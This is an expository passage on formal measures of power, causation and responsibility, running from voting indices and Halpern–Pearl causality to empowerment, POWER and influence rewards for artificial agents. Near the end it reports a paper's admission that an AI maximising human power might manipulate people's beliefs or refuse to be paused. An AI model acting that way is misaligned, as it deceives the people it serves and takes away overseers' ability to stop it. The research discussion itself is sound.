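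Earlier work on causal games assumed that either every agent sees an intervention before choosing a policy or none does. Mishra and colleagues let each agent see a different set of interventions. They start with the agents who see the fewest interventions, find an equilibrium of the game as those agents understand it, and fix their policies. They then apply the next intervention and repeat the process for the agents who know about it. The order of the calculation depends on what each agent knows, regardless of when the agents act.

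The method also covers deception. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob each get one year in prison if both stay silent and two years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets five years. Someone tells Alice that both will go free if both stay silent, but Bob hears nothing. Alice now has a possible reason to stay silent, while Bob still confesses. If she is equally likely to stay silent or confess, the expected total is 4.5 years:

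0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5

Without the offer, both would confess and serve a total of 4 years. The offer of leniency lengthens the expected total. It doesn't matter whether the offer is genuine or a lie, because Bob confesses and so nobody receives the leniency. As with the newspaper and the budget, whoever controls Alice's information has some control over what she does.

The calculation is slow for large games. When a game has several equilibria, Mishra and colleagues choose one at random, so the answer may depend on which one they pick.

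### Chicken and logical time

The game of Chicken has this problem in a simple form. Two drivers, A and B, speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A expects B to swerve, A should go straight, and if A expects B to go straight, A should swerve. The same is true for B. The game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

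A can make B swerve by tearing off the steering wheel and throwing it out of the window, as long as B sees. B can then only get −1 by swerving or −10 by crashing, so B swerves. If B isn't looking, A gives up the ability to swerve and gains nothing. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

A may not need to tear off the wheel. If B is already convinced that A will do it, B will swerve anyway. Some decision theorists say that A comes before B in "logical time", meaning that B treats A's decision as settled and bases its own decision on it, even if A hasn't yet acted. Congress does something similar when it writes a bill to avoid a veto that the president hasn't yet considered.

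Causal games make this idea exact in one case. In Chicken, each driver's best decision rule depends on the other's, so the graph has arrows in both directions between A's rule and B's. A visible commitment by A is an intervention that deletes the arrow into A's rule and leaves the arrow from A's rule to B's. We could say that A comes first in logical time whenever B's rule depends on A's but not vice versa. This resembles Simon's causal ordering, with decision rules in place of the variables in his equations.

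However, this definition applies only after someone has specified who is committed and who knows about it. It doesn't explain how a driver could get ahead just by thinking. A might reason that B will predict A's decision to go straight and will therefore swerve, so A should go straight. If B reasons the same way, they crash. Each might also try to commit as early as possible, before thinking about what the other will do. This rewards the driver who thinks least, provided the other keeps thinking.

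Games between computer programs offer another partial formalisation. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing an act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, a program could cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. Each program can read the other's policy even though neither policy comes first.

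In Chicken, letting two programs read each other's code doesn't settle which should yield. If each program tries to predict the other by running a copy of it, and the copy does the same, neither ever finishes. One has to stop predicting and choose, and the other can then respond to that choice. A full theory of logical time would have to determine which program chooses first from the two programs alone, and no accepted definition does this yet.

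## Who has power when an outcome depends on several agents?

In a committee vote, often no member can pass a bill alone, but some members have more power over the result than others. Suppose a committee has three members, A, B and C, with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a bill needs more than 50 votes to pass. Each member must cast all its votes the same way.

Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a bill needs more than 50 to pass. B and C have only 50 votes between them, so a bill passes exactly when A and at least one other member vote for it. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because each can help pass a bill only by taking A past 50.

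A member is decisive when changing that member's vote alone would change the result. The two best-known measures of voting power both calculate the probability that a member is decisive, under different assumptions about how people vote.

### Two measures of voting power

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) defines an index of each member's voting power. If members join a bill's supporters one at a time, in a random order, the pivotal member is the one who gives the bill a majority. A member's index is the probability of being pivotal. The paper applies the index to the United States Congress, among other bodies.

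| Order of joining | Pivotal member |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. The Shapley–Shubik index is therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. These values always add up to 1, because every order has exactly one pivotal member.

John Banzhaf proposed the other measure in 1965, and Lionel Penrose had suggested much the same idea in 1946. It ignores the order and treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. A is decisive unless B and C both vote no, which gives A a Banzhaf measure of 3/4. B is decisive only when A votes yes and C votes no, so B's measure is 1/4. C's measure is also 1/4. The three measures add up to more than 1 because two members can be decisive in the same vote. For example, if A and B vote yes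 and C votes no, either A or B could defeat the bill by switching.

The random order in the Shapley–Shubik index may seem artificial, since members usually vote at the same time. But we can get the same numbers without it. Suppose each bill has some popularity p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each member votes yes with probability p. Then:

P(A is decisive) = 1 − (1 − p)², which averages 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

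P(B is decisive) = p(1 − p), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

The Shapley–Shubik index suits a committee whose members tend to like the same bills, and the Banzhaf measure suits one whose members make up their minds independently. A has four times as much power as B by the Shapley–Shubik index, but three times as much by the Banzhaf measure.

Neither assumption is likely to describe a real committee exactly. Independent coin tosses are especially unrealistic for large electorates. If a million people voted by coin toss, the yes share would be between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, and real elections are rarely so close. The usual defence is that the measures describe the power a voting rule gives its members before we know anything about them, which is useful for someone designing a committee.

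### Power over the result without power over anyone

The Banzhaf measure equals M(do) for the bill's passing if the other members toss coins. The bill passes with probability 3/4 when we set A's vote to yes and never passes when we set it to no, so M(do) is 3/4. But A's vote has no effect on how B or C votes. We calculate both measures by changing one member's vote and leaving the others alone, so a member can have a high score without influencing any other member. This is why the Shapley–Shubik index and Dahl's measure disagreed in Riker's example of three people.

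Voting records could easily hide A's lack of influence on B. If bills differ in popularity as described above, B votes yes two thirds of the time when A does and one third of the time when A doesn't. Dahl's M for A's power over B is then 1/3, but only because each bill's popularity affects both votes.

Conversely, the measures can miss members' influence on each other. Suppose B always copies C, while A and C still toss coins. Whenever A votes yes, C now decides whether the bill passes, because B votes the same way as C. M(do) for C rises from 1/4 to 1/2. A is now decisive only when C votes yes, so M(do) for A falls from 3/4 to 1/2. C, with one vote, has as much control over the result as A does with 50. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf numbers don't change, because they depend only on how many votes each member has and how many are needed to pass a bill.

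### Is it power or luck?

Someone can also get what they want without being decisive. The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished luck from decisiveness in an article on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. He defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying increases that probability (quoted in Lukes and Haglund, 2005, *Power and Luck*).

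Suppose C wants a bill to pass, and A and B each decide their vote by tossing a coin. If C stays away, the bill passes when A and B both vote yes, which has probability 1/4. If C turns up and votes yes, it passes whenever A votes yes, which has probability 1/2. So C's luck is 1/4 and its decisiveness is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Now suppose A and B happen to want every bill that C wants. C then always gets its way whether or not it votes, so its luck rises to 1 and its decisiveness falls to 0.

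The split between luck and decisiveness depends on what counts as not trying. If C wants the bill to fail, staying away has the same effect as voting no. If A and B again vote by coin toss, C's luck is then 3/4 and its decisiveness is 0.

Under Barry's definition, an agent has more power if it is decisive against a wider range of opposition, not just in one particular vote. In the committee, C can pass a bill that B opposes if A supports it, but can never pass one that A opposes. A can pass a bill against either of the others and can block one that both of them want. These facts stay the same when the members change their minds. Dowding builds this into his definition by considering what an agent could get if other people's preferences were different.

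Dowding also argues that some groups are "systematically lucky", meaning that the structure of society tends to give them what they want without their having to act. His main example is the owners of capital in a country with competitive elections. Governments that face re-election can't risk a move to socialism, so the owners don't need to prevent one. The owners may be powerful as well, but Dowding thinks we can find out only by seeing whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

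Lukes and Haglund object that owners constrain politicians just by carrying on their normal business. A government's chances of re-election depend on what owners do with their money, even if the owners never lobby anyone. Lukes and Haglund also hold that investors exercise power when their choice of where to invest puts strangers out of work, whether or not the investors know about it. Lukes and Haglund therefore reject the assumption that power requires a deliberate, positive act.

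They also think luck is a poor explanation for something that keeps happening. Winning a lottery once may be luck, but a group whose interests match the results year after year probably has that position because of earlier political choices. For example, Scandinavian countries distribute income and welfare quite differently from other capitalist countries. An account limited to the present can miss this history. C might have spent the past ten years persuading A and B, yet look lucky because they now always agree with it.

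We can often tell whether C has power or is just lucky by imagining a change in what C wants. If A and B would then vote differently, C has some control over them; otherwise, C was just lucky. By this test, owners have power if governments choose policies to keep them investing, much as Congress wrote its budget to avoid a veto, but are lucky if governments would choose the same policies anyway. Lukes and Haglund make a good case that governments do choose policies to keep owners investing, but they don't measure how much of the agreement between governments and owners this explains. They accept Dowding's point that benefiting from a result doesn't prove power over it.

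### Who caused a result?

The measures so far describe what members could do before a vote. After the vote, we may want to know whose votes caused the result. Suppose three members with one vote each pass a bill 3–0. If any one of them had voted no, the bill would still have passed 2–1. A but-for cause is something without which the result would not have happened. If only but-for causes count as causes, nobody's vote caused the bill to pass. Philosophers call cases like this overdetermination.

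The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual cause* that handles such cases. It applies to a causal model made up of equations, and an act counts as a cause of an outcome when:

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some change we could make to other variables after which the outcome would still happen with the act but would not happen without it.
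3. The cause contains nothing unnecessary.

If the second member had voted no in the 3–0 vote, the bill would have passed 2–1 with a yes from the first member and failed 1–2 with a no. The first member's vote is therefore a cause, and so are the other two by the same reasoning.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the number of changes to measure how responsible each act is:

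degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes to other variables that would make the act decisive. An act that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. If three members pass a bill by majority rule with a 3–0 vote, k is 1 for each member, so each has a degree of 1/2. If the vote is 2–1, each member of the majority is decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The member who voted no has a degree of 0 for the bill's passing.

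The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't shares of a fixed amount of responsibility. In Chockler and Halpern's voting example, they fall as the majority grows. Each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1 when the vote is 6–5, but only 1/6 when it is 11–0, because five other people would have to change their votes before any one vote mattered. Each of the two officers who closed the same road with separate barriers would have a degree of 1/2.

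### When one cause gets there first

In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. This is called pre-emption. Unlike in the 3–0 vote, most people would say that only Suzy caused the result.

If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, it treats Suzy and Billy identically, so both throws are causes. To distinguish them, we have to add variables for whether each rock hits the bottle:

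Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.

Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit.

The bottle breaks if either rock hits.

Suzy's throw is a cause, because it would have been decisive if Billy hadn't thrown. Billy's throw isn't a cause, even though it would have been decisive if Suzy hadn't thrown, because it fails a restriction that Halpern and Pearl add to the second condition. The outcome must still happen with the act if we set variables on the path from the act to the outcome back to their actual values. Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle, so if we keep it from hitting and also remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break.

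Billy therefore has a degree of responsibility of 0. Suzy's is 1 if we may hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock doesn't hit, because her throw is then decisive without any other changes. But that means imagining that Billy throws at an undisturbed bottle and misses, despite his perfect aim. If we rule this out as unreasonable, we must instead imagine that he doesn't throw. That is one change, so her degree is 1/2.

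So the answer depends on which variables the model includes and which changes we allow. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers this dependence an advantage because people can then argue about which model best describes the world, as lawyers already do. This is reasonable when there is independent evidence for the model, such as a film showing which rock arrived first. It is less reassuring when someone adds variables only to get the answer they expect.

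The Halpern-Pearl definition of causality has also changed several times. Early critics found that it allowed too many hypothetical changes, and Halpern and Pearl tightened it. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern argued that equations alone were still not enough to define causality and added information about what normally happens. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), he proposed a stricter version that allows us to hold other variables only at their actual values.

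Under this stricter version, no single vote causes a 3–0 result, because the bill still passes if one vote changes and the other two stay at yes. Changing two votes would defeat it, so each pair of yes votes is a cause and each vote is only part of one. The rock example becomes simpler. Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle, so we hold that fact fixed and see that the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. Halpern admits he knows no convincing way to show that any one definition is right, and thinks the best we can do is show that a definition is useful.

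### From causes to strategies

Some researchers hold a group of agents responsible for an outcome if the group caused it, and others if the group had a strategy to prevent it. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) connect the two approaches by turning a causal model into a game structure, in which agents choose moves that together lead to a new state.

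The method starts with a causal model, a description of the background conditions, and a list of the variables that represent agents' acts. Each possible value of an act variable becomes a move. An agent whose act depends on another agent's act moves after that agent. Making a move works like an intervention that sets the variable to the chosen value. After the last move, the model's equations determine the values of the remaining variables.

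One example is a car with a distracted driver and an obstacle ahead. A detector signals to a driving assistant, which brakes and prevents a collision. In the game structure, the driver and the detector move first, which gives four combinations. The assistant then brakes or drives on, so there are eight possible endings. The car hits the obstacle in two of them.

Kerkhove and colleagues then consider what happens if one agent departs from the equations while the others keep following them. If the detector sends no signal, the assistant doesn't brake and the car crashes. If the detector signals but the assistant drives on, the car also crashes. Each of these two agents has a strategy that leads to a collision, and each one's actual behaviour is a but-for cause of the car not crashing. The driver has no such strategy, because the car avoids a collision whether the driver brakes or drives on,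 as the driver actually did.

The main result is that whenever a group's acts are a but-for cause of an outcome, the group has a strategy that avoids it, provided everyone else follows the causal model. This is much weaker than α-effectivity, which requires a strategy to work whatever the others do. For instance, the detector can't force a collision if the driver might brake.

Kerkhove and colleagues also state the converse, that a group with such a strategy is a cause, but this needs an extra condition. After a bill passes 3–0, all three members together have a strategy to defeat it by all voting no. But their three votes together are not a cause, because two would be enough and a cause can't contain anything unnecessary. They don't check this in their proof. The converse holds if we also require that no smaller part of the group's acts is already a cause.

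A similar result holds for causes that appear only when we hold other variables fixed, as with Suzy's throw, but we have to know in advance which variables to hold fixed, so we can't use it to discover such causes. For cases where those variables are agents' acts, Kerkhove and colleagues also give a version in which these agents join the group. The converse of this version also requires that the added agents keep doing what they actually did. Without that condition, one member's vote for a bill that passed 3–0 would count as a cause by itself, because two members could have defeated the bill by both switching.

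The construction covers only one set of background conditions at a time, so a case with an attentive driver needs a new game structure. It also assumes that nothing happens by chance and that no two variables depend on each other. Mu and Najib (2026) allow for chance in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, using games in which moves lead to new states with given probabilities. To divide responsibility fairly between agents, they ask what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

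### Power before the vote and responsibility after it

The committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes shows how far power and responsibility can differ. A's Shapley–Shubik index is four times that of B or C before every vote, but the degrees of responsibility depend on how the members vote:

| Votes | Result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vote yes | Passes | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All vote no | Fails | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
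| A votes yes, B and C vote no | Fails | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When all three vote no, A can't pass the bill by switching alone, because 50 votes aren't enough. A, B and C would each need one other member to switch too, so A, the most powerful member, is no more responsible for the result than the others. In the last row, A wanted the bill to pass and had no responsibility for its failure. Suzy and Billy, by contrast, had equal power before they threw, since either could have broken the bottle and neither could have saved it from the other, but only Suzy caused it to break.

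Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* partly connects the two, because it is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to have, given what it knows before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and kill him. Only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern don't intend degree of blame as a complete account of moral blame, which would also have to consider intentions and the available alternatives.

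We can calculate the same quantity for C's yes vote if C thinks that A and B will toss coins to decide their votes. Both vote yes with probability 1/4, which gives C a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for passing the bill. Only A votes yes with probability 1/4, which gives C a degree of 1. Otherwise the bill fails. The total is 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 = 3/8, compared with a Banzhaf measure of 1/4. The difference comes from the unanimous vote, in which C helps to cause the result without being decisive.

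## How is the amount of control measured when agents act repeatedly?

M(do) compares two acts at a single moment. An agent that chooses between two acts ten times in a row has 1,024 possible sequences, and each may lead to a different result. Researchers working on robots and other artificial agents have looked for one number that covers all these sequences. Some of their measures are based on information, some on how many goals an agent could reach, and some on how many options it leaves to others.

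### How much information an act can carry

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. It uses the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information between an act and a result, written I(act; result), is how many bits we learn about the result, on average, by finding out the act. Empowerment is the highest value this can reach, over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its acts:

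empowerment = max I(acts; later state)

Suppose a switch turns a light on or off, but one time in ten the light does the opposite. If A chooses by tossing a coin, the light is on half the time, so someone who doesn't know what A did lacks 1 bit of information about the light. Someone who does know is still unsure because of the faults:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

Knowing A's act therefore gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the light. No other way of choosing the act gives more, so A's empowerment is 0.53 bits. M(do) for the light being on is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

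Weak control scores much lower in bits than on M(do). If the switch worked 55 per cent of the time, M(do) would be 0.1 but empowerment only 0.007 bits. Bits also add up, so ten of the better switches, each with its own light, give 5.3 bits, whereas M(do) cannot exceed 1. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce, so an agent that can reach any of eight rooms has 3 bits.

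An agent has this empowerment even if it never touches the switch, so the measure includes unused power. But it originally included only effects that the agent can perceive. *Empowerment* (2013) describes it as a combined measure of influence on the world and perception of that influence. A policeman who redirected traffic behind his back, without seeing or hearing the result, would gain no empowerment from doing so.

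The original version also considers only sequences of acts fixed in advance. It therefore wrongly assigns 0 bits of control over the gate to the agent who can open it by watching another lamp before lighting its own. In 2011 Philippe Capdepuy extended the definition to agents that respond to what they observe, and his version assigns this agent 1 bit. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from his version.

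There is some evidence that empowerment matches people's sense of being in control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) mentions experiments in which people found situations with low empowerment frustrating and performed better when empowerment was high.

However, empowerment does not depend on what the agent wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has three steps to reach one of four possible goals. A robot can either give the person a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals, or open the way to the goals and disable the board. With the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or none at each step, so their empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With the way open,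 the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none. That makes 13 possible histories, so their empowerment is only log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, and a robot that maximised it would choose the board.

Empowerment also doesn't measure direction. If the switch did the opposite of its label 90 per cent of the time, M(do) would be −0.8, but empowerment would still be 0.53 bits. This is reasonable if the person knows about the fault and can press the other way, but someone who doesn't know will usually get the wrong result.

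### Information about another agent

Empowerment measures "power to". We can try to turn it into a measure of "power over" B by replacing the later state with B's state or acts. Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues did this in 2018 for opponents in a video game. Each opponent maximised the information between its acts and the player's later state. The opponents mostly stayed near the player.

The effect of A's acts on B is hard to measure because it depends on B's policy, which may itself depend on A's. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) warns that the single-agent formula doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents. The simplest solution is to hold B's policy fixed and vary only A's acts, but this misses any change B would make after learning of A's new policy.

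Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used influence over other agents' acts as a reward in training. With one other agent, B, the reward for A is:

influence = D( P(B's act | A's act) ‖ P(B's act) )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second set is the average of B's action probabilities over the acts A might have taken. Averaged over many rounds, the divergence estimates the mutual information between the two agents' acts. With several other agents, A's reward is the sum of the divergences for each of them.

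Unlike empowerment, this measure depends on how often A performs each act. Suppose B copies A 90 per cent of the time. If A chooses between two acts by tossing a coin, the average influence is 0.53 bits. If A performs the same act 99 per cent of the time, the average influence falls to about 0.025 bits, even though B is just as responsive and M(do) is still 0.8. Similarly, a policeman who gives almost every car the same signal would score close to zero even if every driver obeyed him.

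Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two computer games in which agents collect apples and the group does best if they cooperate. They ran three experiments:

1. Some agents received the influence reward, and the others could see what they did. The groups eventually collected significantly more than groups without the reward. In one game, an influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movements revealed apples that another agent couldn't see.
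2. The agents could send each other messages, and the reward encouraged messages that changed what others did. Agents that were more responsive to messages also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other.
3. Each agent learned to predict the others instead of having access to their policies. The influence reward still increased the group's total.

These results suggest that seeking influence can help agents cooperate, at least in these two games. But the formula would also reward a mugger, and Jaques and colleagues accept that influence can be non-cooperative. They argue that messages are safer because a listener will learn to ignore any that don't help it, though they note that this may not protect a listener who meets the speaker only once. The version in the first experiment also requires influencers to act first, so it would not count a president's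 influence over a Congress that anticipates a veto.

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measured influence separately for each situation s:

C(s) = I(A's act; B's next state | s)

C(s) is calculated as if A chose every act with equal probability, so A's habits don't affect it. It can't exceed A's one-step empowerment, which uses the most informative probabilities instead of equal ones. In the experiments, A was a simulated robot arm and B was an object on a table. The arm can move the object only when it is close enough, so C(s) is zero in most situations.

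To estimate C(s), they trained a neural network to predict where the object would be after each act, then compared its predictions for 64 random acts. In a pick-and-place task, this method detected when the arm had influence over the object with an average precision of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Checking whether the arm was touching the object scored 0.77. When rewarded only for influence, the arm learned within 2,000 attempts to pick up the object and hold it in the air. When also rewarded for completing the task, it reached a 60 per cent success rate four times faster than with the task reward alone.

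A robot arm next to the object has influence by this measure even if it moves away, because a different action would have moved the object. This makes the measure suitable for measuring power that an agent has but doesn't use. But Seitzer and colleagues assume that the full state is visible, so no hidden common cause affects both the action and the result. This assumption is much easier to satisfy for a robot arm than for a senator.

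### How many goals an agent could reach

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a measure that they call POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word. It is the best reward an agent could get, averaged over many goals it might have. In a simplified version, where r is a goal that gives each act a a reward:

POWER = average over r of max r(a)

Suppose a building has four rooms, and an agent is equally likely to want to be in any one of them. It gets 1 for reaching the room it wants and 0 otherwise. In a hall with doors to three of the rooms, its POWER is 3/4. If it enters one of them and the door locks behind it, its POWER falls to 1/4. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, the best policies for many different goals tend to keep POWER high.

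Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, extended the definition to several players who choose their acts independently. To find a player's POWER, we fix the policies of all the other players and ask how well this player could do against them:

POWER(i) = average over i's goals of max (i's expected reward, given the others' policies)

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same number c, whatever their goals and actions. Stavrianos proved that the players' POWERs in such a game add up to at least c, and that they add up to exactly c only if every player's policy is a best response for each goal it might have, so that the policies form a Nash equilibrium. These results follow because the players' actual expected rewards add up to c, and the best expected reward a player could get is never lower than its actual one.

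Suppose the winner in matching pennies gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so c = 1. In equilibrium, both players toss their coins, and neither can average more than 1/2, so their POWERs add up to 1. Now suppose both always play heads. A always wins, so A's POWER is 1. B always loses but could always win by switching to tails, so B's POWER is also 1, and the total is 2.

Total POWER can rise when people play badly, even if they are competing for a fixed prize. This is because POWER isn't the same as reward, and a player's mistakes give the opponent more POWER. For example, two beginners at chess could each win easily by playing well against the other's mistakes. One objection is that the total shouldn't rise, since the players can't all be better off, and one suggestion is to count only each player's share of the total.

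The reply is right about each player separately, but adding their POWERs together is still misleading because it counts the same prize twice. Each player could win if the other kept playing heads, but they can't both win the same round.

The theorem also allows one player to reduce another's POWER without increasing its own. Suppose A switches from always playing heads to tossing a coin, while B keeps playing heads. A's POWER is still 1, because A could always win by going back to heads, but B's POWER falls from 1 to 1/2.

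Stavrianos also suspects that if all players have identical rewards, their POWERs add up to the total they would have in the best case. This can't be true at every equilibrium. Suppose two drivers each get 2 if both keep left, 1 if both keep right and 0 if they choose different sides. If both keep right, neither can get more than 1 by switching alone, so their POWERs add up to 2 instead of 4.

The multi-agent definition covers only a single round, and Stavrianos left sequences of acts for later work. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, offer a measure for longer interactions. For each goal g that a person might have, they calculate C(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then:

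power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum is over all the goals, and ζ is a number greater than 1, for which Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can be sure of reaching any of eight goals has 3 bits of power. With ζ = 2, someone with an even chance of reaching any of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, the same as someone who can reach only one goal but is certain to reach it. The measure therefore favours reliable options over a larger number of uncertain ones.

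C(g) depends on a model of how people behave, so an exit that someone would never find adds nothing to their power. This seems right, but a poor model of people will then give a poor measure of their power.

Reaching goals requires influence, so this kind of power sets a minimum for empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that anyone who can be sure of reaching each of four separate goals must have at least 2 bits of empowerment. But the person with the useless board had 9 bits and couldn't reach any goal. Even in 50,000 randomly generated situations without such useless switches, the two measures gave only moderately similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.58.

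Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to increase people's power, with more weight on those who have least. Such a system would itself have a lot of power over people, since their options would depend on its choices. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), acknowledges that the system might manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to be paused if that increased their total power. Helping one person can also reduce another's power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of the test environments.

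### How many options an agent removes

We can also measure A's power over B by how many of B's options A takes away. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, do this for people and robots moving around a grid. Each agent has 17 possible acts, which are to stay put or to move one to four steps in any of four directions. An act is feasible if it doesn't cause a collision. If n is the number of feasible acts B has, then:

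reduction = (n if A had stayed put − n given what A did) / (n if A had stayed put)

The result is negative if A's movement gives B more room. For a group, we calculate n as if every member had stayed put. This matters when two agents block the same path, because removing only one of them may not free it.

Suppose B can move up to four steps along a street, and officers A and C each put up a barrier. A barrier at the third step blocks moves of three or four steps, while one at the fourth step blocks only a four-step move. Each officer's action is compared with not putting up a barrier.

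| Barriers | Reduction by A | Reduction by C | Reduction by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's at the third step, C's in another street | 2/17 | 0 | 2/17 |
| A's at the third step, C's at the fourth | 1/16 | 0 | 2/17 |
| Both at the third step | 0 | 0 | 2/17 |

In the first row, A has what George and colleagues call *solo* influence, because A reduces B's options by itself. In the second row, C has *mediated* influence, because removing C's barrier makes no difference while A's remains, but removing both frees one more move than removing A's alone. In the third row, the officers have *coupled* influence, because neither makes a difference alone but together they do.

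In one simulation, a robot crossed the path of seven pedestrians. Measuring each agent's effect individually showed that the robot restricted three of the pedestrians, while measuring the effects of groups showed that it helped restrict all seven. George and colleagues also ran 250 random cases for each of three kinds of movement. Group effects were strongest when agents crossed an intersection aggressively, and weaker when the affected agent was further from the others. The agents didn't react to each other, so the simulations don't test how well the measure works when B adapts to A.

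Using standing still as the baseline also has an odd result. Someone who blocks a doorway by standing still has no influence by this measure, because their action is the same as the baseline.

### Which of these measure power over another agent?

Empowerment and an agent's own POWER measure power to. Both can be higher for someone who is able to pick up a lost wallet in an empty street, where there is nobody to have power over. To measure A's power over B, we can use the information that A's acts carry to B's acts, the change A can make in B's POWER, or the share of B's options that A removes. These give different answers in simple cases:

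| Case | Information to B's acts | Change in B's POWER | Reduction in B's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gunman can get B's wallet by threatening him | Yes | Yes | No |
| A guard can lock B in a room where B wants to stay anyway | No | Yes | Yes |
| A man on a corner chooses which side everyone drives on, and they don't mind which | Yes | No | No |

B can still refuse the gunman, so the gunman removes none of B's options. The guard's lock lowers B's POWER because B might have wanted to leave, even though it doesn't change what B does. The man on the corner controls what the drivers do without making them better or worse off.

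If B has only one possible goal, the largest change A can make in B's POWER equals Karlsson's measure, the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs that A can leave B with. Averaging over many goals also captures the guard's power over someone who is content to stay in the locked room, but it requires a list of B's possible goals. If the list doesn't include leaving the room, the lock doesn't change B's POWER.

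## Can observation show who controls whom?

Suppose A and B sit on a committee and have voted thousands of times. Each votes yes half the time, and they agree 90 per cent of the time:

| | B votes yes | B votes no |
|---|---|---|
| **A votes yes** | 45% | 5% |
| **A votes no** | 5% | 45% |

At least three arrangements would produce these figures:

1. A tosses a coin to decide how to vote, and B copies A 90 per cent of the time.
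2. B tosses the coin, and A copies B 90 per cent of the time.
3. An adviser tosses the coin and tells both of them the result. Each independently follows the advice about 94.7 per cent of the time. They agree when both follow it or both ignore it, which has probability 0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.90.

Dahl's M is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in both directions in all three cases. The effects of an intervention differ:

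| | M(do) for A's vote on B's | M(do) for B's vote on A's |
|---|---|---|
| **A leads** | 0.8 | 0 |
| **B leads** | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Adviser leads both** | 0 | 0 |

We could find out who leads with two experiments, first setting A's vote from outside and watching B, then setting B's vote and watching A. The first experiment alone would show whether A leads, but if A doesn't, we still couldn't tell whether B or the adviser does.

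More records of the votes would not help without experiments, because all three arrangements produce exactly the same percentages. A quantity is identifiable if the available data and stated assumptions fix it uniquely. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, define this more exactly by requiring that any two processes that give the quantity different values also give different probabilities to what we can observe. M(do) is not identifiable here because it fails this condition.

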